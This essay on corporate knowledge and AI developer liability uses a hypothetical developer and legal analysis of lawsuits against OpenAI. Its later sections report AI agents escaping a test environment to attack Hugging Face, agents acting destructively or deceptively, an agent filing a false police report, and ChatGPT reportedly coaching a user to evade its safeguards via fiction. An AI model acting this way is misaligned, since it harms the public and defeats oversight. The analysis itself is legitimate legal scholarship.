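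It therefore seems possible to structure a company so that it avoids liability for crimes requiring knowledge, if the designers act early, have a plausible reason and leave no evidence that they wanted executives to stay ignorant. This would be harder in the United States than in England. Under US law, any employee's guilt can become the company's, so Northfold would have to ensure that nobody who knew of the danger helped bring about the release. In England, it would only have to keep the knowledge below the level of senior managers. Neither arrangement would protect the company from a negligence claim, because a reasonable developer's executives would have asked for the results. Both would also give shareholders better evidence for a *Caremark* claim.

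### Measuring what a company could have found out

Perrier proposes measuring how easily a company could have established a fact, instead of looking for an employee who knew it. The proposal draws on the philosophical theory of extended cognition, according to which a notebook or a phone can be part of a person's mind. On this view, databases and AI systems can be part of a company's mind. Each way of checking a fact gets a score between 0 and 1:

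score = (1 − error rate) ÷ (1 + time taken ÷ reference time)

The reference time reflects how long a check may reasonably take in the circumstances. The company's score for a fact is the score of its best available check, and a court would set a threshold above which the company counts as knowing. A company that ran the check has actual knowledge, and one that could have run it but didn't has constructive knowledge. Perrier sees willful blindness in avoiding an easy check, which a company could do by filtering out alerts or disabling a search index. The executive who switched off Northfold's logging in variant C did something very similar.

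The result depends heavily on the choice of reference time and threshold. Suppose Northfold's six-week study has a 10% error rate. With a reference time of 26 weeks, the study scores 0.9 ÷ (1 + 6/26), or about 0.73, but with a reference time of six weeks, it scores 0.45. Under a threshold of 0.7, which Perrier uses in a simulation, Northfold has constructive knowledge only in the first case. The paper leaves the reference time to context and the choice of thresholds partly to future research.

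The simulation compares two fictional firms searching 62 invented documents, some of which disguise wrongdoing with phrases such as "market harmony" for price fixing. One firm searches by keyword, while the other searches by meaning and has GPT-4 check the results. The second firm scored 0.83 on each of the four test questions. The keyword search failed on two questions. It answered the other two without error but scored only about 0.63, below the threshold, because it took about six seconds instead of two. This result is odd, because no judge would excuse a company for searching a few seconds more slowly.

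A deeper problem is that the score measures how easy a fact was to discover, not whether anyone suspected it. Willful blindness depends on what people believed, and every company has many easy checks that it never thinks of running. In the simulation, the supposedly blind firm had merely used a poor search tool. Perrier accepts that a court would need evidence of a deliberate choice, but the score doesn't provide that evidence. The measure is better suited to negligence, where how easily a careful company would have learned of the danger is directly relevant.

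### AI warnings that no human reads

Suppose Northfold's monitoring system flags the attacker's conversations, but the alerts sit in a queue that nobody checks. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang 2026) explains that AI systems are property under current law. Slabe adds that an AI is neither an employee nor a senior manager, and has no guilty mind for a court to attribute to the company. Even the Bank of New England instruction pooled only what employees knew. Under existing rules, Northfold probably doesn't count as knowing what the alerts say, even though it has them.

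After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed its own evaluation runs and, according to Slabe, disclosed three intrusions that had gone unnoticed. If no employee had noticed them before the review, a court would have had no knowledge to attribute to Anthropic until then.

The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis, whose work Slabe discusses, would in effect treat an AI system as a company's employee if the company controls it and benefits from what it does. Courts would infer a guilty state of mind from patterns of harmful conduct, though Slabe warns that these patterns may be hard to prove. Perrier more directly treats a company as having actual knowledge of a problem when a reliable monitoring system detects it.

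False alarms make that hard to accept. Suppose the system checks 10 million conversations, of which ten are dangerous. It catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, or about 10,000. Fewer than one alert in a thousand is genuine, yet the overall error rate is only about 0.1%, so a fast system would score close to 1. An employee who read one of these alerts would not know that the user was planning an attack, and it would be strange to say that Northfold knew because a computer had stored the alert. Perrier also recommends checking whether a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right, which could expose the problem but is not part of the score.

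Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and during an internal test one might write that it has found a way around its own safeguards. This written reasoning is also uncertain evidence because, as Perrier acknowledges, it is often unclear whether such text contributes to what the model then does.

Unread warnings are more useful as evidence about the people who left them unread. If an executive believed the alerts would probably reveal an attack and dismissed the reviewers to avoid finding out, a court could treat her as willfully blind. If Northfold simply had more alerts than its staff could read, the families could argue that a careful developer would have ranked them by urgency or hired more reviewers.

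## Crimes committed by users: what a developer must know to share liability

In all three variants, a user commits the murders with help from Northfold's model. Northfold is probably not his accomplice, whom federal law would punish as if they had committed the crime, although its managers may be certain that some of their users are criminals. An accomplice has to help on purpose, and a company that offers everyone the same service rarely intends to help with a crime.

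### What makes someone an accomplice

The U.S. Supreme Court restated the federal criminal test for aiding and abetting in 2025, in *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*. The defendant must take an active step to further the crime and intend to make it easier to commit. The Court quoted Judge Learned Hand, who wrote in 1938 that an accomplice takes part in a crime "as in something that he wishes to bring about". This level of fault is close to purpose. A hardware shop owner who knows that burglars buy some of his crowbars is not their accomplice, but he may become one if he recommends the best crowbar for forcing a particular neighbour's door.

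Failing to act rarely makes someone liable unless another law imposes a duty to act. English law also requires an intention to assist or encourage the crime, according to Krook, but very little encouragement is enough. In one English case, the court said that a husband who replies "oh goody" when told that someone intends to kill his wife has encouraged the killer.

Victims can also sue an accomplice for damages. They usually have to prove that the person the defendant helped wrongfully injured them, that the defendant was generally aware of playing a role in something illegal, and that the defendant knowingly gave substantial help. The defendant doesn't have to know every detail of the plan. Courts weigh the help and the knowledge together, so weak evidence of one requires stronger evidence of the other.

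### Knowing that some users are criminals

In 2017, a gunman acting for ISIS killed 39 people in an Istanbul nightclub. One victim's family sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a statute that makes people liable for aiding and abetting terrorism. The family alleged that the companies had known for years that ISIS used their platforms to recruit members and raise money, and that their algorithms recommended its posts.

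The U.S. Supreme Court, in *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), unanimously rejected the claim. It accepted that the companies knew they played some role in ISIS's activities. But the companies had treated ISIS like any other user, and the family did not allege that the gunman had planned the attack on their platforms. The complaint was mostly about the companies' failure to remove ISIS, and the family identified no duty to cut off customers who use a service for crime.

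Northfold's victims have a stronger case in one respect, because the attacker used the model to prepare the attack itself. They would still have to show that someone at Northfold meant to help him.

In *Smith & Wesson*, Mexico sued American gun manufacturers whose weapons had reached drug cartels, accusing them of a "see-no-evil" approach to the shops that sold their guns. The Court had little doubt that some shops sold guns illegally and that the manufacturers knew it, but Mexico lost. It had not identified the shops or any particular illegal sale, and the manufacturers sold only to distributors, which supplied the shops. A company can be an accomplice to a whole category of crimes without knowing about each one, but its help must then be "pervasive, systemic, and culpable".

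The Court contrasted this with *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), in which a mail-order pharmacy was guilty of helping a small-town doctor distribute morphine. An average doctor needed no more than 400 quarter-grain tablets a year. This doctor bought 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets every month, at least 300 times as much morphine. The federal narcotics bureau had warned the pharmacy that lawbreaking doctors were using it as a source. The pharmacy gave the doctor special discounts on his largest orders and pressed him to buy more.

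### Cox v. Sony

On 25 March 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*, a copyright case about a company that kept serving customers it had reason to think were breaking the law. Cox provides internet access to about six million subscribers. In roughly two years, a tracking firm sent it 163,148 notices identifying connections that people had used to share music illegally. Cox cut off 32 subscribers for infringement during the period covered by the suit, and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox said that its warnings and suspensions had stopped 98% of the infringement identified. At trial, a jury ordered Cox to pay Sony and other music companies $1 billion.

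All nine justices ruled for Cox. Justice Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a provider is liable for a user's infringement only if it intended people to use its service to infringe. A copyright owner can prove that intent only by showing that the provider actively encouraged infringement or that the service has no substantial lawful use. Knowing about infringement and doing too little to stop it is not enough. The Copyright Act does not expressly make anyone liable for other people's infringement, and the majority declined to extend liability beyond the Court's earlier cases. In one, Sony escaped liability for selling video recorders because people could use them lawfully to watch a programme later. In another, file-sharing companies faced liability because they had promoted their software as a tool for piracy.

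Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed with the result but thought the rule too narrow. She wrote that it would let a provider sell a connection, without liability, to a customer who explains that his last provider cut him off for piracy. She would let courts infer intent from sufficiently specific knowledge. Someone who hands over a gun, certain that the recipient will shoot somebody, could be liable even without wanting anyone shot. Cox did not have that kind of knowledge, because each notice identified only a connection, which a whole household or coffee shop might share.

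The ruling governs copyright, so it does not decide when a company is an accomplice to murder. If courts applied the majority's approach to AI, a developer of a general-purpose model would be well protected, since most people use such models lawfully. Sotomayor's approach would be riskier for developers, because a developer that keeps logs can often see from them what a particular account holder is trying to do, whereas an internet provider cannot tell who is behind a connection.

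### Backpage and FedEx

Just Security compares two American prosecutions to distinguish a criminal's helper from an indifferent supplier. In 2018, federal prosecutors charged seven people who had created or run Backpage, a website known for prostitution advertisements. Two officers pleaded guilty and testified against their colleagues, and prosecutors won convictions against three more at trial. The main charge, facilitating prostitution, requires an intent similar to that for aiding and abetting, though it is technically a different offense.

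In 2014, prosecutors charged FedEx with drug offences for carrying parcels for illegal online pharmacies. They alleged that FedEx continued after warnings from two federal agencies and Congress, and after learning that some pharmacy owners had been arrested. The prosecutors dropped the case four days into the trial without explanation. The judge had asked to hear from two drug enforcement agents who had been in regular contact with FedEx and had never told it to stop shipping for any online pharmacy.

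| | Backpage | FedEx |
|---|---|---|
| How specific was the help? | Staff edited individual advertisements to hide what they were selling, and coached advertisers on getting past the site's moderators | It delivered parcels, and did nothing extra to help pharmacies evade the authorities |
| Did the help mainly serve criminals? | The coaching was useful only to people advertising illegal services | Illegal pharmacies received the same service as other customers |
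| Was the business built around them? | It pursued prostitution advertisements after its rival Craigslist closed its adult section | The pharmacies' parcels were a small fraction of its deliveries |

The FedEx case ended without a ruling, so it set no precedent that protects other suppliers, though it is evidence of how hard these charges are to prove. UPS, a competitor, had paid $40 million to settle similar allegations.

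An ordinary AI developer resembles FedEx on the second and third points, because it sells a general-purpose model mostly to law-abiding people. The first point is harder because FedEx carried a sealed box, while a user can describe a failed experiment to a model and learn what to change. That help is at least as specific as Backpage's rewriting of advertisements. But people at Backpage did the rewriting, and they knew why. An AI developer's staff may never have heard of the user their model helps, and the model has no guilty mind for a court to attribute to them.

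Federal prosecutors have also signalled restraint. In August 2025 Matthew Galeotti, a senior Justice Department official quoted by Just Security, said that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime". He was talking about digital assets such as cryptocurrency, but added that the law is "technology neutral". His remarks do not bind state prosecutors.

### Variant C: switching off the logs

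In variant C, an executive switched off the system that stored and flagged suspicious conversations, so nobody at Northfold saw the attacker's messages. A prosecutor might argue that she was willfully blind and that the law should therefore treat her as knowing what the logs would have contained. But it is hard to identify which fact she thought highly probable. Suppose that Northfold has 10 million users and she believes that one in 5 million is planning a biological attack. She would expect two such users and put the chance of at least one at about 86%, but she would put the chance that any particular account belongs to such a user at one in 5 million.

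If she switched off the logs to avoid confirming her suspicion, a court could treat her as knowing that somebody was probably planning an attack, but such general awareness was not enough in *Taamneh*. Suppose instead that a reviewer had already told her about one alarming account, and she switched off the logs to avoid seeing what its owner asked next. She would then be like the gambler in Posner's example who changes his route to avoid seeing his own house, and a court could treat her as knowing about that user.

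Even then, willful blindness would establish only the executive's knowledge, not that she wanted the attack to succeed. She may have wanted to save money, protect users' privacy or avoid bad news, none of which shows a wish to help a murderer. Sotomayor's reasoning would not easily establish intent either, because Sotomayor would infer it only from certainty or near certainty, and willful blindness requires only a high probability.

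Switching off the logs could still support a case built on other evidence. Backpage had capped the number of alerts it sent to a national child protection centre, and prosecutors used this as one sign of its intent. If Northfold had advertised that nobody would be watching, or had courted users banned by other developers, the missing logs would look like part of a service for criminals. But in variant C, all users got the same unmonitored model.

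The executive is at greater risk of a manslaughter charge based on recklessness, which does not require that she wanted anyone to die. Northfold had released a model without knowing how dangerous it was, and was relying on the logs to catch what its tests had missed. If she understood this and turned off the logging anyway, jurors might find that she consciously disregarded a serious risk. Keeping the existing system on would probably have cost little, which also helps a civil claim for recklessness. The prosecution would still have to show that the logs would have led staff to the attacker in time.

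### Repeated reports about one account

Now suppose the logs stay on and Northfold receives three reports about one customer. A laboratory supplier writes that the customer tried to buy equipment under a false name. His flatmate writes that he talks about killing commuters. Then one of Northfold's own reviewers finds a conversation in which he asks how to release a pathogen in a particular railway station. Management reads all three reports and leaves his account open.

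Northfold now knows about a particular person and a particular crime, so a case against it would avoid the main weakness in Mexico's case and the one Sotomayor saw in Sony's. That knowledge may still not be enough for aiding and abetting. In *Smith & Wesson*, the Court thought it "far from clear" that selling to a known lawbreaker on the same terms as everyone else could ever count. A prosecutor would want evidence of special help, like the discounts in *Direct Sales*. Northfold would have given such help after a warning if the customer complained that the biology filter was blocking him and an account manager removed it to keep his business.

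Under Sotomayor's approach, the victims might not need to prove special treatment, but the reports would have to show that the attack was almost certain. The flatmate's letter alone would not show this, because flatmates sometimes quarrel and exaggerate. The reviewer's report comes much closer. If management had stopped opening reports about this customer because it expected them to be true, willful blindness would be far more useful to a prosecutor than in variant C, because management would have avoided learning a fact about one identified user.

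The reports would probably do more to prove recklessness. Each day Northfold keeps answering this customer's questions, it knowingly runs a specific risk that it could end by closing his account. Its position would then be much closer to that of Marjorie Knoller, who ignored repeated warnings about her dogs.

### The Florida criminal investigation

Florida prosecutors are considering whether OpenAI was an accomplice to a shooting. On 17 April 2025, a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University. Prosecutors charged Phoenix Ikner with two counts of murder and several of attempted murder. In April 2026, after prosecutors reviewed Ikner's conversations with ChatGPT, the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation of the company.

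*Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) sets out the theory that anyone who "aids, abets, or counsels" a crime in Florida may be as guilty as the person who commits it. Uthmeier said, "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder".

The theory's main weakness is that ChatGPT is not a person. Krook discusses the English case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who told a chatbot in 2021 that he planned to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II. The chatbot called his plan "very wise" and told him he could do it. Krook thinks a human who said this would probably have been guilty as an accessory, and reports that the judge considered the chatbot's encouragement part of the reason for Chail's crime. But the judge did not address whether the company that made the chatbot was liable. Florida would need evidence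 of what people at OpenAI knew and intended, not only of what ChatGPT wrote.

The subpoenas may be a first step towards that evidence. Prosecutors demanded OpenAI's policies and training materials from March 2024 to April 2026 on users who threaten to harm themselves or others, and on reporting possible crimes to the police. They also asked for lists of executives and of everyone working on ChatGPT on three dates, the last being the day of the shooting. These documents could identify who decided how OpenAI handled threats, but they would not by themselves prove that anyone there knew about Ikner before he opened fire. The attorney general did not allege in the statement that anyone did.

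OpenAI denies responsibility. Its spokeswoman told Schneider (2026), in *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI to see if ChatGPT is responsible*, that the chatbot gave factual answers that were widely available online and did not encourage anything illegal. She added that the company had volunteered information to the police and was cooperating. Not encouraging the crime would be an important defence. That the answers were publicly available is less decisive, because a person who deliberately helps a killer is an accomplice even if the killer could have found the same help in a library.

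Uthmeier also filed a civil suit against OpenAI on 1 June. On 29 September, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (Rohrer, 2026) still referred to "possible criminal charges", which suggests that prosecutors had not yet brought any. By then Uthmeier had said he would seek new criminal penalties for technology companies whose AI products abet crimes (The News Service of Florida, *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes*, 2026).

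### The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits

In another case, OpenAI had noticed the attacker months before the attack. On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before shooting herself. OpenAI has acknowledged that it banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 because of how she was using it, and that she opened a second one. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not told the police about the banned account.

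Victims' families filed seven suits in a federal court in California. Students and staff filed 30 more in September 2026, and the province is also suing (Chiang, 2026, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*). The plaintiffs allege negligence. The September suits also accuse OpenAI of aiding and abetting the attack by giving the shooter "substantial assistance and encouragement" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*). Harrison Dupré also cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's leaders debated warning the police and decided against it.

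The ban makes the aiding and abetting claim harder to prove. A company that closes a customer's account is not obviously trying to help her, and the second account matters much less if nobody at OpenAI knew it was hers. The plaintiffs may rely instead on what ChatGPT wrote. The magazine Mother Jones has reported that ChatGPT advised Van Rootselaar to get around its safeguards by describing mass shootings as fictional. This resembles the coaching that Backpage gave its advertisers, except that the advice reportedly came from a model and no employee chose to give it.

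The ban helps the plaintiffs' negligence claim because it is evidence that OpenAI recognised a danger. The plaintiffs would still have to persuade the court that the company had a duty to alert the police or to keep her from returning, and that doing so would probably have prevented the attack about eight months later. Altman's apology does not settle either point.

No court has decided whether OpenAI is liable. In September, the company filed dozens of motions to dismiss the suits, arguing that the courts of British Columbia should hear them (Weichel, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, 2026). The province's premier blamed OpenAI for the September suits, accusing it of walking away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026).

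On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered that most of the shooter's conversations be released on 8 December, but withheld for now those about weapons and explosives. She called ChatGPT's responses to the shooter a "central issue" in the suits, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Her order was about public access, so it did not decide whether those responses were unlawful or contributed to the attack.

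### Whether a developer without logs is safer

OpenAI could debate whether to call the police only because it had noticed the user's conversations. If it had kept no logs and reviewed no conversations, the plaintiffs could not say it had known about this user. A developer might therefore conclude that monitoring is a legal risk.

For aiding and abetting, a developer that reads users' conversations may acquire the specific knowledge that was missing in *Taamneh* and *Cox*, while one that never looks has only general awareness. Not looking gives a developer only a modest advantage, because even specific knowledge is seldom enough for liability without some further act of help. A developer that responds to what it finds by closing accounts and warning the police of real threats also gives a jury good reason to doubt that it wanted the crime to succeed.

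Negligence law reduces the advantage further, because it takes into account what a reasonable developer would have discovered. If careful developers of similarly dangerous models monitor for misuse, keeping no logs may itself be negligent. Northfold is in an especially weak position in variant C. It had already built the system and presumably thought it useful, so it can hardly argue that monitoring was impractical.

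The victims would still face two difficulties, one of which is establishing a duty. In *Taamneh*, the Court remarked that the family had identified no duty to cut off criminal customers, which would help a developer argue that it had no duty to look for them. The victims could answer that the platforms only carried what other people had written, whereas Northfold's model wrote the instructions.

Proof is also difficult. Krook points out that, without chat logs, it may be impossible to tell whether a model departed from its user's instructions or the user had bypassed its safeguards. The logs might also have shown whether the model's help made any difference. In the motel drowning case, the absent lifeguard would have been a witness, and the California court shifted the burden of proof to the motel. A court could similarly require Northfold to prove that monitoring would not have prevented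 the attack. Otherwise, Northfold could benefit from having destroyed its own ability to see what happened.

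## Proving what a developer knew: test records, warnings and current lawsuits

Executives rarely admit that they expected someone to get hurt, so plaintiffs and prosecutors have to infer what the executives knew from memos, test results and the timing of decisions. Recent suits against AI developers, most of them against OpenAI, show what this evidence can look like.

### Inferring a state of mind

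Direct evidence against Northfold's chief executive would be an email saying that she is cancelling the study because she doesn't want to see the result. Jurors can also infer her reason from other facts, called circumstantial evidence, and may convict on that evidence alone. For example, if computer records show that she opened the biologists' memo at 9:10 and cancelled the study at 9:40, jurors could conclude that the memo prompted the cancellation.

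A prosecutor has to show that someone had found signs of danger, that the warning reached the chief executive before she decided to release the model, and that she understood it. Proof can fail at any of these steps. Email records may show that she received a 90-page report but not that she read the warning about biological attacks on page 70. Her later conduct can supply the missing evidence. If she asked a colleague that afternoon whether the company's insurance covered biological attacks, she had probably read the warning.

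California judges tell criminal jurors that if circumstantial evidence reasonably supports both the conclusion that the defendant had the required mental state and the conclusion that the defendant did not, they must choose the second. If the chief executive had also learned at 9:30 that a competitor was about to launch, she would have another explanation for cancelling the study at 9:40. Jurors in a negligence case would not have to choose between the explanations, because cancelling the study may have been careless either way.

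### What each kind of record can show

An evaluation result is usually the best evidence that a developer knew about a dangerous capability, because it concerns a specific danger in a specific model. Its value depends on which version the testers used, when they finished and who read the result. A test the developer runs after release can show that the danger could have been detected earlier, but not that anyone had detected it before then.

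A company can hardly deny knowing what it has published in its own safety reports. The Florida Attorney General's Office *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI quotes the company's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, in which OpenAI warned that the model might give "advice on committing crimes" in response to unsafe requests. OpenAI therefore knew that this kind of failure was possible. The warning does not show how often a later model would fail, however, and because OpenAI published it, Florida will find it harder to argue that the company hid the problem.

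A safety framework shows which precautions the company itself thought necessary. Given its framework, Northfold's managers cannot plausibly claim that they never thought of an uplift study, although the framework does not show what the study would have found. Review procedures can also create records. OpenAI signed a binding agreement with California in 2025 that requires an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a newsletter's summary of a Politico report. The committee's minutes could show who heard a warning and when.

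Jurors may treat a tester's internal objection as proof that management was warned, even though the hearsay rule generally stops them from treating it as proof that the tester was right. Management's reply is often more revealing. A reply saying the problem has been fixed supports a defence, while one that acknowledges the problem and orders the release anyway is close to an admission of recklessness.

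Incident logs can show a pattern. The first time an AI agent gets out of a test environment, the developer may call it an accident, but by the tenth time it should know that the environment does not work. It is crucial to establish when staff learned of each incident, because incidents they discover later in old logs are weak evidence of what they knew at the time.

Whistleblowers can describe meetings that left no written record, but some of their best-known statements are about a company's priorities. Jan Leike, who co-led an OpenAI team working on the control of future AI systems, wrote after resigning in May 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His statement does not show that anyone knew of a specific danger in the model OpenAI had just released. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) cites an accusation by OpenAI's former chief scientist,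 Ilya Sutskever, that Altman showed a "consistent pattern of lying". Courts generally don't let jurors infer from a person's past lies that he lied on the occasion in question. The accusation would be more useful for challenging Altman's credibility if he testified.

### Executives' warnings about catastrophe

In November 2026, the consumer group Public Citizen and three other organisations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, relying heavily on what the companies and their leaders had said about AI. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, written for the plaintiffs, quotes Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world". It also cites Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that the future of AI will go "really, really badly". Anthropic also told potential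 investors that a catastrophic AI incident might do more harm than the whole insurance industry could cover.

These statements make it hard for the companies to argue that nobody could have foreseen serious harm. But they are much weaker evidence that anyone knew a specific model was dangerous. Altman, for example, made his remark years before ChatGPT existed.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why a test result is stronger evidence than a routine speech about catastrophe. Suppose Northfold's chief executive initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the model can help a novice make a biological weapon. The evaluation gives a positive result for 80% of dangerous models and, mistakenly, for 10% of safe ones. Of 1,000 such models, 100 would be dangerous and 900 safe. The evaluation would give positive results for 80 of the dangerous models and 90 of the safe ones, so 80 of the 170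 positive results would be correct. After a positive result, she should therefore raise her estimate to about 47%. If she gives the same speech about catastrophe before every launch, the speech is no reason to change the estimate.

General warnings can still strengthen a case based on specific ones. An executive who has spent years telling audiences that engineered viruses could kill millions cannot easily claim she didn't understand the biologists' memo.

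The plaintiffs also cite specific incidents, including an AI agent's unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and another agent's false report to the Philadelphia police. These incidents are better evidence that the developers now know their controls sometimes fail. Present knowledge matters most here because the plaintiffs want an injunction, a court order about future conduct, rather than compensation for past harm. They may face an obstacle before the court considers what the developers knew, because California requires private plaintiffs in unfair-competition cases to show that they lost money or property.

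### Discovery and legal privilege

Plaintiffs often begin with little more than press reports and published documents. After they sue, they can obtain the defendant's records through discovery, in which each side may demand documents and question witnesses under oath. The families suing Northfold would ask for the test results, the messages about the launch date and the names of everyone who received the memo.

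A state attorney general can demand records before suing. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) announced such a demand to OpenAI about seven weeks before the state sued. California says OpenAI responded to its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. If so, the state may have filed suit with few internal documents. Companies can legitimately dispute how much a subpoena covers, so a thin response does not prove a cover-up.

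Trade secrecy seldom keeps important records out of a case, since a judge can limit who sees them. PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets* describes orders, cited by xAI, that restricted training data to "Attorneys' Eyes Only" in cases involving OpenAI and Perplexity. A company also cannot withhold its records on the ground that they would incriminate it, although an executive may refuse to testify against herself.

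A company that reasonably expects a lawsuit must preserve the relevant records. If it destroys electronic records to keep them from the other side, a federal judge may tell jurors to presume that the records were unfavourable to the company. This rule would probably not help the victims in variant C, because the executive stopped the logging before anyone expected a suit.

Attorney-client privilege lets a company withhold confidential communications with its lawyers about legal advice. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court applied it to conversations between a company's lawyers and its ordinary employees, but held that it does not protect the underlying facts. If Northfold's red-teamers write to a company lawyer asking whether their findings create a legal risk, Northfold can probably withhold the letter, but the families can still ask the red-teamers what they found.

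Northfold might try to protect the evaluation itself by having its lawyers commission it. A related rule protects "work product", material that a company or its lawyers prepare because they expect litigation. After a data breach, Capital One used this rule to try to withhold a report its lawyers had commissioned from the security firm Mandiant. In 2020, a federal court ordered the bank to hand the report over because it would have needed a similar one for business reasons anyway. A test that a developer's own safety framework requires before every release looks even more like ordinary business. A lawyer's memo about the company's chances in court would be much better protected.

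Even genuine legal advice loses its privilege if the client sought it in order to commit a crime or fraud, and a company that defends itself by saying it followed its lawyers' advice must normally disclose that advice. In its suit, the Florida Attorney General's Office, citing a New Yorker article, alleges that Altman told OpenAI's president in 2023 that, on the advice of legal counsel, a new model did not need a safety review. The company's general counsel reportedly replied that he was "confused where sam got that impression". If OpenAI relied on such advice as a defence, Florida could ask to see what the lawyers had said.

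### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman in August. The *First Amended Complaint*, by their lawyers at Edelson PC, gives the family's account. Like the other complaints against OpenAI, it contains allegations, not court findings.

The family alleges that Altman moved the launch of GPT-4o, the model Adam used, to 13 May 2024 to get ahead of a Google event by one day. It also alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week to meet that date, and that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time for red-teaming. An unnamed employee later said that the company "planned the launch after-party" before knowing whether the model was safe to launch.

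If this is true, OpenAI's leaders knew that their testing was incomplete, but not necessarily that GPT-4o might encourage a suicidal teenager. The team that later called the testing "squeezed" was responsible for catastrophic risks, so OpenAI could argue that a longer evaluation would have looked mainly for other dangers. The family attributes the one-week figure to press reports. Florida and Tech Justice Law make the same allegation, but their complaints add no evidence if they rely on the same reports.

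OpenAI's own publications provide more specific evidence. When it released GPT-5 in August 2025, it also published scores for GPT-4o. The older model scored 100% on a self-harm test made up of single-question conversations, but 73.5% in longer conversations, which are closer to how Adam used it. The family infers that OpenAI had originally relied almost entirely on the easier test. If so, that would be good evidence of negligence, because a more realistic test could have revealed the weakness. But a score published in 2025 does not show that anyone knew about the weakness when OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024.

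On the day the family sued, OpenAI wrote in a blog post that it had "learned over time" that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. The family argues that OpenAI either discovered this in the shortened tests and released GPT-4o anyway, or discovered it in the months after release and kept the model available. The first possibility resembles variant B. The second could still show recklessness, but only if OpenAI learned of the problem early enough to protect Adam.

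OpenAI's software also flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. Unless an employee saw the flags, they are evidence only of what OpenAI could have known about Adam.

The family's best evidence of a deliberate choice may be a change in the model's instructions. Five days before the launch, OpenAI replaced a rule requiring ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm with a rule that it should not "change or quit the conversation". TIME reported that the new guidance also prohibited the model from encouraging or enabling self-harm. Somebody at OpenAI wrote and approved the change, so it was deliberate, but they may have believed that it was safer to keep talking to a person in crisis than to end the conversation.

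OpenAI denies that it caused Adam's death. It argues that he broke its terms of use and deliberately worked around its safeguards, and that ChatGPT directed him to sources of help more than 100 times, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*. Lawler's *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites terms of use violations* reports that the company has also invoked Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from liability for what other people post. Whether that law covers text written by the company's own model is disputed.

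OpenAI's lawyers called Adam's use of ChatGPT "unforeseeable" in a passage quoted by Futurism. That claim will be hard to defend, because OpenAI had tested the model for self-harm and its terms specifically prohibited such use. The company also says it tested GPT-4o thoroughly. The family's lawyer replied that OpenAI had not addressed the claim that it rushed the model to market, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI pushes back in teen suicide lawsuit*. The original test plan and the messages about the launch date would do much to settle this dispute, and the family can demand both in discovery.

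### California v. OpenAI

In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of the company's research environment, reached the public internet and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents working together. OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later.

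California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models "it knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment without proper oversight. According to the complaint, OpenAI knew that the models could find new security flaws and carry out cyberattacks by themselves, and knew that they sometimes took destructive or deceptive actions to complete a task.

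The state also accuses OpenAI of deliberately removing safeguards during testing. This alone is weak evidence of recklessness, because careful evaluators remove safeguards to find out what a model can do. The accusation is much more serious if OpenAI had reason to think the test environment would not contain a model without safeguards.

California alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had already escaped. Staff who saw the signs and ignored them may have been reckless, but staff who missed them were at most negligent. By pleading both, the state avoids choosing between them before it has seen the internal records.

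California adds that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If OpenAI knew about many of those incidents before July, it can hardly call the attack a surprise. But the state also says that OpenAI and others have identified similar attacks since then, so OpenAI may have learned of some of the 80 incidents only after July. A list showing when OpenAI learned of each incident would be far more useful to a court than the total.

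OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). He added that the suit seemed to single out OpenAI for a challenge every major AI lab has identified. That claim might help OpenAI show that its precautions were no worse than its competitors', but it also suggests that the danger was well known in the industry.

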